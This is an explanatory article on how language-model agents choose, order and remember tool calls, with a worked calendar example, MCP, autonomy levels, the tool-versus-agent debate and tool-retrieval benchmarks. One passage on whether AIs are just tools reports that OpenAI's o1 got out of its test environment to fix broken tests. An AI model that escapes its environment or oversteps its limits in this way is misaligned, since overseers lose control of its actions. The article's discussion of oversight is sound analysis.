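# How language-model agents choose, order and remember tool calls, and how people keep directing them

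## What a tool-using language-model agent is

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop, using each result to decide what to do next. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search, a database query or a file edit. People use these agents to write software, answer customers, research questions on the web and manage calendars.

The model only reads and writes text. Other software picks the tool calls out of that text, runs them and returns the results, which the model reads before it writes again. Without that software, a model can still describe an action, but a person has to perform it. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the model lists the steps (open the calendar, find the document, send the email), the person carries them out one at a time, and the model has to guess what happened in between.

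### The parts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The average number of words per token varies by model. Morph's *Claude Context Window Size (2026)* (2026) reports that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words on newer Claude models and about 750,000 on older ones. Morph, a software vendor, attributes these figures to Anthropic, which develops Claude.

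The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that the model can read at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text the model was trained on. Standing instructions, earlier messages, documents, tool definitions, tool results and the answer the model is writing all take up room in it. Recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and other Claude models have one of 200,000. Accuracy and recall fall as the text grows longer, so a bigger window does not guarantee that the model will use it well.

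A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, a description of what it does and the format of its parameters. The example below defines an invented calendar tool, following the layout in OpenAI's guide *Function calling*. It is written in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data.

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Move an existing calendar event to a new start time.",
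  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string", "description": "ID from search_events"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "description": "e.g. 2026-10-09T14:00"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "start"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

OpenAI's system inserts tool definitions into the standing instructions at the start of the context window, using a syntax the model was trained on, and bills them as input like any other text. The model never receives the code behind the tool, so it relies on the description even when the description is wrong and the code is correct.

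A tool call is the model's structured request to run one tool with stated arguments. Each call carries an identifier so that the software can match the result to the request, and one response may contain several calls. The "strict" setting in the example makes the arguments fit the declared format but doesn't ensure that their values are correct, so a valid call can still move the wrong meeting.

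The harness is the software around the model that supplies its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". Typically, the harness sends the model a request with the tool definitions and the person's message. If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool and sends a new request with the original messages, the model's response and the result. It repeats this until the model stops making calls. The result of a call, such as data, an error message or a test result, is called an observation.

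### The loop in formulas

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, write the loop down compactly. In slightly simplified notation:

```
a(t)    ~  π( m(t), D )
y(t+1)  =  Exec( a(t) )
m(t+1)  =  f( m(t), a(t), y(t+1) )
```

At step t, the agent's memory m(t) contains the conversation so far, the agent's past actions and their results. D is the set of tool definitions visible to the model. The model, π, produces an action a(t), which is either a reply in ordinary language or a tool call consisting of a chosen tool and its input. The sign ~ means "drawn from". The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and one of them is sampled, so the same memory and tools can lead to different actions on different runs.

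Exec runs the tool outside the model, and y(t+1) is the observation. When the action is a plain reply, there is nothing to run and y(t+1) is empty. The function f builds the next memory from the old memory, the action and the observation. In the simplest harness, f appends the new text to the old. For long tasks, f can include compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, model the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model. "Partially observable" means that the environment has a true state, such as the actual contents of a calendar, and the agent only gets observations of it. If a colleague books a free slot a second after the agent has looked it up, m(t) will not reflect the booking until another tool call reveals it.

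Yang and colleagues also point out that each step's output adds to the input cost of the next. In the simple case, where the instructions, definitions and request take F tokens and every step adds s more, a harness that appends every step sends the model nF + s·n(n−1)/2 tokens over n steps. This total is quadratic in n, so Yang and colleagues overstate the growth when they call it exponential. With F = 2,000 and s = 500, five steps take 15,000 tokens and fifty steps take 712,500. The last of those fifty requests is only 26,500 tokens long, so on a task like this the cost becomes a problem well before the context window does. Providers can charge less for text stored from an earlier request, but as Anthropic notes, stored text still occupies the window.

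### One request, step by step

In this invented example, Dana's assistant has four tools: `search_events`, `find_free_time`, `move_event` and `send_email`. The second column of the table shows only the new text at each step. The model also receives everything in the rows above it, including its earlier calls.

| Step | New text in the context window | What the model writes | Where Dana could step in |
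|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions: "You manage Dana's calendar. Today is Wednesday 7 October 2026." Four tool definitions. Dana's request: "Move tomorrow's budget review with Priya to Friday afternoon and let her know." | `search_events(text="budget review", date="2026-10-08")` | Word the request more tightly; withhold a tool |
| 2 | "ev_381, Budget review, Thu 8 Oct, 10:00–10:45, Dana, Priya (priya@example.com)" | `find_free_time(event_id="ev_381", date="2026-10-09", after="13:00")` | Point out that this is the wrong meeting |
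| 3 | "All free: 14:00–15:00, 16:00–17:00" | `move_event(event_id="ev_381", start="2026-10-09T14:00")` | Choose 16:00; refuse the move |
| 4 | "ev_381 moved to Fri 9 Oct, 14:00–14:45" | `send_email(to="priya@example.com", body="Our budget review is now on Friday at 14:00.")` | Edit the email or stop it |
| 5 | "Sent" | "The budget review is now on Friday at 14:00, and Priya has an email about it." | Check the result; move the meeting back |

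In each of the first four rows, the agent chooses a tool from the same four definitions. It also chooses the order. `move_event` needs an event ID, so the agent had to search first, but the harness didn't require it to check for free time, and it could have emailed Priya to ask which hour she preferred before moving anything. Remembering here means that earlier text is still in the context window. The agent uses the ID from step 2 in its call at step 3, and uses Priya's address again at step 4. If the harness had dropped the search result to save space, the agent would have had to search again or make something up.

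Dana chose Friday afternoon. The agent chose 14:00 over 16:00 without asking her, and its closing message doesn't mention the second slot. This is a minor issue in a calendar but would be more serious in a payroll system. The closing message alone doesn't quite give Dana visible human direction, which means being able to see which goals, limits and choices were hers and which were the agent's, and to change them.

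Intervening also matters more at some steps than at others. The first two calls only read the calendar. The third changes it, but Dana can change it back. Once the agent sends the email, she can send a correction but cannot recall the original.

Every opening in the last column depends on the harness's design. Between the model's request and the tool's execution, a harness can show a permission prompt, write a log or refuse the call, or it can simply run the tool. Anthropic offers developers a ready-made component that runs the loop automatically, but Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* recommends writing the loop by hand when they need human approval or custom logging. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, where the loop may repeat several times before the developer's application receives anything. The application then gets a record of what ran, too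 late for anyone at Dana's end to refuse a search.

### The Model Context Protocol

A harness needs some way to reach the calendar and the mail system. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common way to make such connections, so that a service can offer its tools once and any compatible application can use them. MCP was partly inspired by the Language Server Protocol, which did the same for programming languages and code editors, according to an earlier version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025).

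MCP divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that Dana uses. It creates one client for each server it connects to, and each server exposes the tools of a service. The client sends a `tools/list` message and receives the tool definitions. When the model selects a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and passes the result back to the model. The host keeps the full conversation and handles permissions. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not have access to the whole conversation or to the other servers.

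This separation is limited because the model writes the arguments and can put anything from the conversation into them. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore recommends that applications show a tool's inputs to the user before sending them, and that a person always be able to deny a call. Both recommendations are marked "SHOULD" rather than "MUST", the word used for binding rules, and the protocol doesn't prescribe any particular way of interacting with the user. Dana therefore can't tell whether she will see a prompt just from knowing that her calendar tool uses MCP.

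The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol changed where some of an agent's memory is kept. Earlier versions let a server keep hidden session state. Now each request stands alone, and a server that needs continuity returns a handle, an ordinary string such as a shopping-basket number, which the model must repeat in later calls. In the release announcement, the developers report that this works better because the model can see the handle and carry it between tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They base this on experience rather than a measured comparison. A person reading the record can also find the handle, but the agent can lose it if somebody trims its history.

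The same version lets a tool stop in the middle of a call to ask the user for missing information or confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, said it wants to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or to check before running a query that would delete data.

MCP is now very widely used. The project counts close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) lists over 950 servers in the Claude directory. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so the download count is a poor guide to how many people use agents.

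### From outside scripts to trained behaviour

In early language-model agents, code around the model handled most of the planning, tool use and memory. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces how this changed. One early system, LLM+P, handed planning to a separate symbolic planner. Tool use began as single calls that a program parsed and ran, then became a loop under ReAct, a prompting method that alternates written reasoning with actions. Other programs summarised old conversations or fetched past records from a database. The survey writes the agent's action in these systems as a = f_pipeline(π), the output of the model π after a hand-built pipeline has shaped it. Developers then began to train these abilities into the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of having it copy worked examples. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to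 plan this way, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 learned when and how to call tools, and in MemAct the model learns to edit its context as one of its actions. The survey defines the end point as π_agent ≡ π, meaning that the agent is the model. *LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed and covers work up to early 2026, finds the same shift from surrounding code into the model. The definition is accurate for how an agent chooses actions, but it overstates the model's role in a whole working agent. Training has moved the choice of tools, their order and part of the memory into the model, while the surrounding code, or harness, still runs the calls, fills the context window and determines whether anyone sees a call before it takes effect.

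## Using AI as a passive tool compared with delegating to an agent

A passive tool is an AI system that produces an output when asked and leaves every further step to the person. When people delegate to an agent, they hand some of those steps to the model. The same model can be used either way, because the harness determines what happens to its output.

Suppose Dana, from the calendar example, has to choose a supplier of cardboard boxes and wants a comparison of the candidates. She could ask a chatbot without tools what to look for, collect the quotes herself, paste them in and ask for a table. She could upload the quotes to a workflow, a program whose steps a developer has fixed: a model extracts the price, delivery time and minimum order from each quote, code rejects any quote with a missing field, and the model writes a summary. She could use an agent that searches the web, shows her a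 shortlist and proposed criteria, and waits for her answer before continuing. Or she could give an agent the request and get a finished comparison back.

| Decision | Chatbot | Fixed workflow | Agent that asks at set points | Agent that runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Dana | Dana, within what the developer built | Dana | Dana; the agent fills in whatever she left vague |
| Method, such as which criteria count | Dana | Developer | Agent proposes, Dana decides | Agent |
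| Tool | Dana | Developer | Agent, from the tools it has | Agent, from the tools it has |
| Order | Dana | Developer | Agent, between the set points | Agent |
| Stopping point | Dana | Developer | Agent, unless Dana asks for more | Agent, or a limit in the harness |
| Check | Dana | Developer's code, then Dana | Dana, at the set points and the end | Agent, then Dana if she looks |

Suppose one supplier doesn't publish its prices. With the chatbot, Dana knows the price is missing because she has no quote to paste. The workflow rejects the supplier under a rule that the developer may have written months ago. The agent that asks can list the supplier without a price, and Dana can phone for one. The agent that runs alone may drop the supplier without telling her. All four can produce the same table, so Dana can't tell from it who decided how to handle the missing price.

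Even the first column slightly overstates Dana's role. If she asks the chatbot what to look for and adopts the criteria it lists, the method is only partly hers.

### Workflows and agents

In a note recommending Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024), Willison complains that people use the word "agent" in many senses and that most assume everyone else shares theirs. The post distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

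Anthropic describes several kinds of workflow. Prompt chaining passes the output of one model call to the next, with optional checks in code between them, as in Dana's second arrangement. Routing sorts requests and sends each kind to its own process. Parallelization splits a task into independent parts, or runs the same task several times and combines the answers. In an evaluator-optimizer workflow, one model call writes a response, another criticises it, and the two steps repeat. Anthropic also counts orchestrator-workers as a workflow, although a central model decides the subtasks. That pattern is close to an agent, so workflows and agents differ by degree.

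The post recommends the simplest arrangement that works, which may be a single model call. Workflows suit well-defined tasks because they are predictable, and agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. For example, a workflow could extract the same three figures from every supplier's quote, while finding the suppliers is closer to a job for an agent. This advice comes from Anthropic's work with dozens of teams, and the post gives no measured comparison.

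Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. If each step had an independent 98% chance of being right, all twenty steps of a task would be right about 67% of the time, and all fifty steps of a longer one about 36%. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent can notice a bad result and repair it, but a wrong assumption at the start can also spoil everything after it. Anthropic therefore recommends testing agents in a sandbox (a closed environment), checking progress against tool results at each step, pausing for a person at checkpoints and limiting the number of iterations.

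### The debate over tool AI

The question of whether AI should act or only advise is older than language-model agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of a future AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that the institute took it for granted that such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can then change the settings, choose another route or ignore the advice. In simplified form, he compared two programs:

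```
both:    find the action A that scores highest on P, given data D
tool:    show A, its likely effects and other high-scoring actions
agent:   execute A
```

P is the quantity to maximise, such as a short travel time. Both programs share the first step, so a programmer who can separate it from the second can leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought intelligence probably divides this way, though he was not highly confident. He also argued that a tool has no reason to mislead its user, because neither of its steps instructs it to make P high in the world.

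One objection was that good advice needs fresh data, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend what to collect next, and perhaps run a short list of safe queries itself. People could then stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. Another objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power. He replied that such a person would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security against reckless builders.

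Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will not stay tools. The first reason is economic. People who ask for directions want to arrive, and a system that takes them there is worth more than one that advises them. A person in the loop also limits its speed. By Amdahl's law, if the person accounts for a share h of the total time and the machine's share becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

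```
1 / ( h + (1 − h)/s )
```

which can never exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast. If Dana's reviews take ten minutes of a forty-minute job, a faster agent can make the job at most four times as fast.

Gwern also doubts that the person's checking stays useful. The more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and a summary may leave out the drawback that would have mattered to them. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, players first used the program to catch blunders and later chose among the moves it suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

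The second reason is that agency can make a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to try next. AlphaGo, a Go program, first learned to predict human moves and reached superhuman strength only after playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, provided that it can learn when acting doesn't help, since an agent that only answers is a tool. The proof doesn't cover safety risks, such as an agent sending the wrong email.

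In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that people will want systems that act, but argues that general intelligence need not take the form of one general agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources and time. His main example is a translation system, which could draw on vast knowledge of the world and still do nothing except turn one text into another. Agents are one kind of product in this scheme, and developers build and test each one for a particular purpose.

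Drexler also gives a reason why competition might leave some decisions to people. Markets and battlefields favor handing tactical control to machines because fast reactions matter there. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, so a person has time to evaluate advice about them. This answers Gwern's trading example fairly well. A trader would lose the trade by waiting ten minutes, but Dana can wait that long before signing a supply contract.

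### How the predictions compare with current agents

Karnofsky's separation of choosing from doing still applies to agents, because the harness can hold back a tool call before it runs. His description of what the person would see fits less well, because a language model produces a single action and the harness usually has no ranked list of alternatives to show, whereas Google Maps has scores for several routes and can display them. If Dana asks why the agent chose a supplier, the model generates more text as an explanation, which may not match whatever produced the choice.

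The assumption of fixed data is more clearly wrong. An agent's third call depends on what the first two return, so before the agent starts, it can show Dana a plan that may change, but not the whole calculation. Read-only searches resemble the safe queries that Karnofsky allowed, although even a search can leak private text through its arguments.

The move from hand-built tool loops to trained tool use shows that Gwern was right about the direction of development. The evidence is mixed for the stronger claim that the most intelligent systems have to learn by acting. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool in Karnofsky's sense would learn. Gwern has since noted that GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents after that kind of training. Text-only training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will behave like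 a passive tool once someone gives it tools to call.

Drexler's scheme fits the way companies package AI better than it fits the models themselves. Developers release fixed versions and give them particular jobs, as he expected. But one general model can now translate, write code and search the web, so the harness, the instructions and the available tools often set the limits of a service. A developer can widen those limits by adding an email tool, without changing the model.

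His distinction between tactics and strategy is also hard to maintain within a single task. When an agent searching the web leaves out a supplier with no published price, that looks like a tactical step. But if that supplier was the cheapest, the agent has made the strategic decision before Dana sees any advice.

### Levels of autonomy by the person's role

The four arrangements in Dana's table leave out many intermediate cases. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's role.

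| Level | Person's role | Who plans | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person | Direct the work, call for help, accept or reject suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over a task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the person's feedback | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Resolve blockers, supply passwords, approve or refuse consequential actions |
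| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues imagine the same research assistant at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request. At level 2, the assistant reports that an article is behind a paywall, and the user decides to skip it. At level 3, it might ask the user what the final report should be like. At level 4, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks only for confirmation. Their main point is that developers choose the level, and a very capable agent can still operate at a low one.

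They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only call a calculator has low agency, but high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. The distinction helps classify Dana's fixed workflow, which needs little from her and leaves the model little to decide. A scale based on the user's role leaves out the developer, who made most of the workflow's decisions in advance.

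A higher level doesn't always mean more danger. Feng and colleagues observe that a level 4 agent that can do something risky after one simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no approval. The difference depends on whether the person reads the request, and the section on approving individual actions gives the measured rates.

They propose finding an agent's level by running it alone on a set of tasks, then adding human help in stages until it reaches a chosen success rate. They report no results from this test. It should work when the harness forces the agent to wait for an answer, because the agent will then fail when nobody is there. An agent that asks but carries on without a reply could pass alone and be rated level 5 even though its developer intended level 3.

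### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a broader version of the view that people can choose how much control to keep. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they group AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies a great deal without becoming independent actors. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. In a reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens summarises their argument that control rests mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will make up a growing part of people's jobs. On this view, Dana spends less time comparing suppliers and more time setting limits for the agent and checking what it did.

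Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the largest effects to come slowly, because building applications and getting people to adopt them take longer than inventing methods. In reply, oliviahelens accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of the inference, but it doesn't show that people will lose control, and oliviahelens thinks the essay's policy conclusions may still be correct.

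*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises a more damaging objection to the word "tool". It argues that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be. It says that training a system to solve harder problems tends to make it more persistent and agent-like, and that companies have commercial reasons to continue. Its examples include OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If training produces such behaviour without developers asking for it, their choice of an autonomy level is less secure than Feng and colleagues suggest.

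Narayanan and Kapoor's position doesn't depend on the model following instructions, however, because a harness can withhold a tool either way. The disagreement is therefore about whether limits outside the model will hold as models get better at finding gaps in them. The o1 case is a reason not to assume that they will, and Dana can control an agent only to the extent that her harness actually enforces limits on it.

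### Observability, predictability and directability

Researchers who study teams of people and machines use three requirements to make the idea of visible human direction more precise. Observability means each team member can see the relevant parts of what the others are doing and what they know. Predictability means each can anticipate the others' actions well enough to rely on them. Directability means each can influence what the others do next.

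For Dana, observability includes seeing that the agent left out a supplier and why. A log of two hundred web requests might contain this information, but it would be hard to find. She could see it more easily in a line in the comparison, such as "You chose price and delivery time; the agent excluded one supplier because it had no public price." The agent also needs information about Dana's decisions. If she rules out a supplier over the phone, the agent can't take account of that until somebody tells it.

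A user can leave an agent alone when its behavior is predictable. Before it starts, she needs to know that it will search freely, that it won't contact a supplier without asking, and roughly when it will come back to her. Workflows are predictable because their steps are fixed, but an agent's steps vary from run to run, so it is easier to guarantee particular limits than to forecast every call.

Directability means that she can restore the missing supplier or change the criteria, and that the agent's later work follows the change. At level 5, Feng and colleagues give the user a log and an off-switch, so she could see the agent pursuing the wrong criteria but could only stop it. Being able to intervene is also little use if she can't see what needs changing.

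A developer could test each requirement with the supplier task. Before the run, Dana predicts which actions the agent will take without asking. Halfway through, she changes a criterion, and the developer checks whether the final ranking reflects the change. Afterwards, she says which choices in the comparison she made, and the developer compares her answers with the trace, the stored record of inputs, calls, results and approvals.

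## How an agent chooses which tools to call

Every tool call involves four decisions: whether the request needs a tool, which tools are candidates, which candidate to use and what arguments to give it. Dana's calendar assistant had only four tools, so its harness could show the model all of them. A company that connects its agents to hundreds of tools often adds a search step to find candidates, and the model can't choose a tool that the search misses.

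### Deciding whether a tool is needed

Developers usually let the model decide whether to call a tool at all. *Tool and Agent Selection for Large Language Model Agents in Production* (2025), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, describes a common setting, `tool_choice=auto`, under which the model calls a tool only when it judges one necessary. For example, the model can answer from its training if Dana asks what a budget review is, but it has to call a tool to find out when hers is.

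Some requests should not lead to a tool call. If Dana asks for a meeting room and the agent has no tool for booking one, it should decline. If Dana asks it to email Priya and the company employs two people of that name, it should ask which one Dana means.

Most experiments on tool choice give the model only requests that some tool can handle, and some force it to call exactly one tool, so a model isn't penalized for always calling something. In *System 1 agents* (2026), nearly a quarter of the 2,126 test requests should not lead straight to a call, because no available tool can handle them (307) or a required argument is missing (174). The agent can choose "none of these" and checks whether the selected tool can do the job. Nobody was available to answer questions during the test, so the agent listed missing arguments in its plan instead of asking for them.

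### Why large catalogues cause trouble

The simplest way to find candidate tools is to show the model every tool definition. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes an agent connected to five workplace services, whose 58 tool definitions take up roughly 55,000 tokens. GitHub's 35 tools account for about 26,000 of these and Slack's 11 for about 21,000. A harness that resends the definitions at every step sends about 2.75 million tokens over fifty steps, although stored text may be billed at a discount. Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens, about two thirds of a 200,000-token context window.

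Accuracy also falls as the list of tools grows. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) tested three small, now fairly old models on 500 requests each. Every list contained one correct tool and distractors sampled from a large catalogue. The table gives the share of requests for which the model picked the correct tool.

| Model | 10 tools | 50 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
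| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.4% with 500 tools but 65% with 2,000. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found a similar decline on another benchmark, from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. With 752 tools from an Alibaba Cloud catalogue, the definitions no longer fitted in the model's context window.

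Anthropic's developer guide *Tool search tool* reports a significant decline at 30 to 50 tools. The HumanMCP figures don't show a sharp drop in that range. The three models lost five to six points between 10 and 50 tools and another three to five between 50 and 100. Gemini then lost less than one point between 100 and 500.

How similar the tools are may matter more than how many there are. Sampled distractor tools often have little to do with the request, whereas a company's catalogue contains many similar tools. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. If Dana asks the agent to tell the budget team about a new time, either tool could look right, but the second would post the message to a whole channel.

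HumanMCP's requests are also tidier than real ones. One model wrote them from the tool definitions and another checked them, so they contain few typos or fragments. Some name the tool, because one of the five imagined user types is an expert who does so.

### Searching for tools on demand

Tool retrieval means searching a large catalogue for the few tools whose definitions the model will see. A harness can run the search once, before the model starts, or give the model a search tool to use when needed.

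Anthropic's guide describes the second arrangement:

1. The developer supplies every definition and marks most of them for deferred loading. The guide recommends keeping the three to five most used tools loaded from the start.
2. The model sees those few tools and a search tool.
3. When it needs something else, it writes a search query, either in ordinary language or as a text pattern such as `get_.*_data`.
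4. Anthropic's system compares the query with the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments, and returns three to five matches.
5. The full definitions of those matches enter the context window, and the model picks one and calls it.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, search cut the text in the window before work began from about 77,000 tokens to about 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported these figures for its own product in a November 2025 announcement that doesn't give the number of tasks. Opus 4.5 gained far fewer points, but search still removed about two fifths of its errors, compared with about half of Opus 4's.

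*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested on-demand search on a far larger catalogue, in a simulated software company with more than 18,000 tools, almost 17,000 of them for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The agent received one tool for finding other tools and one for calling them. On office tasks, agents with this search scored 5.39 points higher on average than agents using a web browser and cost $2.06 less per task. Agents that received the correct tools at the start scored 13.79 points higher than the browser agents. The smaller models did much worse when they had to search for tools, but GPT-5 did almost as well with search as with the correct tools.

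Even the best models with access to search failed almost completely on seven harder Azure tasks, such as repairing a broken application. A request to fix an application doesn't resemble the name of a tool like `list_managed_identities`, so the agent has to diagnose part of the problem before it knows what to search for. The agents also misdiagnosed faults and stopped after implementing part of a solution, and better retrieval alone would not fix those errors.

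Even a good search can return several plausible tools. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) calls this "tool uncertainty" and points out that trying the candidates one after another fills the context window with failed attempts. Its method, BRIA, investigates candidates in separate branches and then adopts a useful one. On each of two benchmarks, none of the four other methods tested was both cheaper and more accurate than BRIA.

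### Recall and completeness

Suppose Dana asks the agent to reorder cardboard boxes and tell the warehouse when they will arrive. The agent needs tools to check the stock, find the last order, look up the supplier, create a purchase order, add the delivery to a calendar and send an email. If the search finds five of the six tools but misses the one that creates purchase orders, the agent can't order the boxes.

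Two measures distinguish these results. For a request q, let R(q) be the set of required tools and L_k(q) the first k tools the search returns.

```
recall at k        =  average over requests of  |R(q) ∩ L_k(q)| / |R(q)|
completeness at k  =  share of requests for which  R(q) ⊆ L_k(q)
```

Dana's request scores 5/6 on recall and 0 on completeness. If a search finds each of six required tools with probability 0.8, independently of the others, its average recall is 80%, but it finds all six only 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. To find all six 90% of the time, it would need to find each tool with probability of about 0.983.

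*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) shows how an average score can hide poor results on requests that need several tools. In ToolRet, a benchmark of 7,961 requests, 55% need only one tool. Zhang tested five search methods on it, and their completeness at 10 was between 58% and 67% on single-tool requests but between 8% and 17% on requests that needed four or more tools. The method that did best on single-tool requests was no longer the best when a request needed two or three, so a developer who chose by the overall score could pick the wrong method.

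### Zhang's comparison of six ways to search

Zhang then compared six retrieval structures on two sets of tasks. The first was 345 requests from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, with a catalogue of 456 operations. Each request typically needs six tools, and experts have labelled which tools produce inputs for others. The second was 103 tasks from MCP-Bench, with 257 tools from real MCP servers. The sets of tools these tasks require are less certain because Zhang derived them from the plans of the program that generated the tasks, and other sets might also work.

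The table gives completeness at 16 and the median number of language-model calls that the search itself makes per request.

| Structure | How it finds tools | AppWorld | MCP-Bench | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat search (three versions) | Scores every description against the request | 0–6.4% | 12.6–33.0% | 0 |
| Decomposition | A model splits the request, then each part gets its own search | 3.5% | 35.9% | 1 |
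| Hierarchy (AnyTool) | Models browse through apps or servers to their tools | 30.1% | 39.8% | 31 on AppWorld, 38 on MCP-Bench |
| Server, then tool (MCP-Zero) | A model names a service and an operation, and code matches them | 0% | 24.3% | 1 |
| Dependency graph (Graph-of-Skills) | Follows links between tools that produce a value and tools that use it | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0, after a model helps build the graph |
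| Trained on sets (COLT) | Learns from labelled requests which tools belong together | 32.8% | 58.3% | 0 |

He also ran a simplified version of HYSET, another method trained on sets. It completed no AppWorld requests and 3.9% of MCP-Bench tasks, but he warns that these numbers don't represent the full method.

COLT and AnyTool are statistically tied on AppWorld, and COLT is clearly ahead on MCP-Bench. AnyTool needs no training, but it uses 90,000 to 100,000 tokens and takes about five minutes on a typical request before the agent starts work. COLT adds no model calls, but a developer first has to collect requests labelled with the right tools from the same catalogue. Zhang used 90 labelled requests for AppWorld and about 75 at a time for MCP-Bench. COLT's score also fell further between AppWorld's normal test set and its harder one, from 59% to 17%, while AnyTool's fell from 43% to 23%.

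Completeness should be measured separately from recall because it can stay low even when recall rises a lot. On AppWorld, decomposition reached 42% recall at 16, compared with 19% for a flat search using the same text-matching model, but completeness rose only from 2.0% to 3.5%. Misses do cluster somewhat in the same requests. If every request needed six tools and misses were independent, COLT's 70% recall on AppWorld would give about 12% completeness, but its measured completeness was 33%.

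The methods also failed in different ways. On AppWorld, COLT had ranked 58% of its missing tools between 17th and 50th, so a longer list or a second ranking step could recover many of them. AnyTool usually found the operation that the request named but stopped before finding the tools that supplied its inputs. This was the main cause in 162 of its 241 incomplete requests. In Dana's case, it would find the tool for creating a purchase order but miss the one that looks up the supplier's ID. When flat search and the dependency graph failed, they had usually missed the main operation itself. The graph also had a problem on MCP-Bench, where no tool declares its output format, so code alone could not work out which tools supply inputs to others.

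Zhang tested whether missing tools affect task success by running an AppWorld agent on 60 tasks with the first 16 tools on COLT's list. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which these included every required tool, but on only 2 of the other 39. Because those 39 tasks might also have been harder, Zhang also ran the agent with exactly the required tools. It then succeeded on 26 of the 39, so missing tools explain most of the gap, but the agent still failed on a third of those tasks. Across all 60 tasks, it used about twice as many input tokens with COLT's list as with only the required tools.

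This test is harsher than one that allows on-demand search, because the agent could not look for a missing tool after it had started. Zhang also didn't test showing the agent every tool. Each catalogue takes around 60,000 tokens and fits in the context window, so his results don't show that retrieval would beat showing the whole catalogue. DeepSeek-V3.2 handled every step that needed a language model. A stronger model might help AnyTool in particular, since Zhang cites a comparison in which replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.1 lowered task success by 37.6 points in hierarchical systems and 11.9 points in flat ones.

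### How many tools to show

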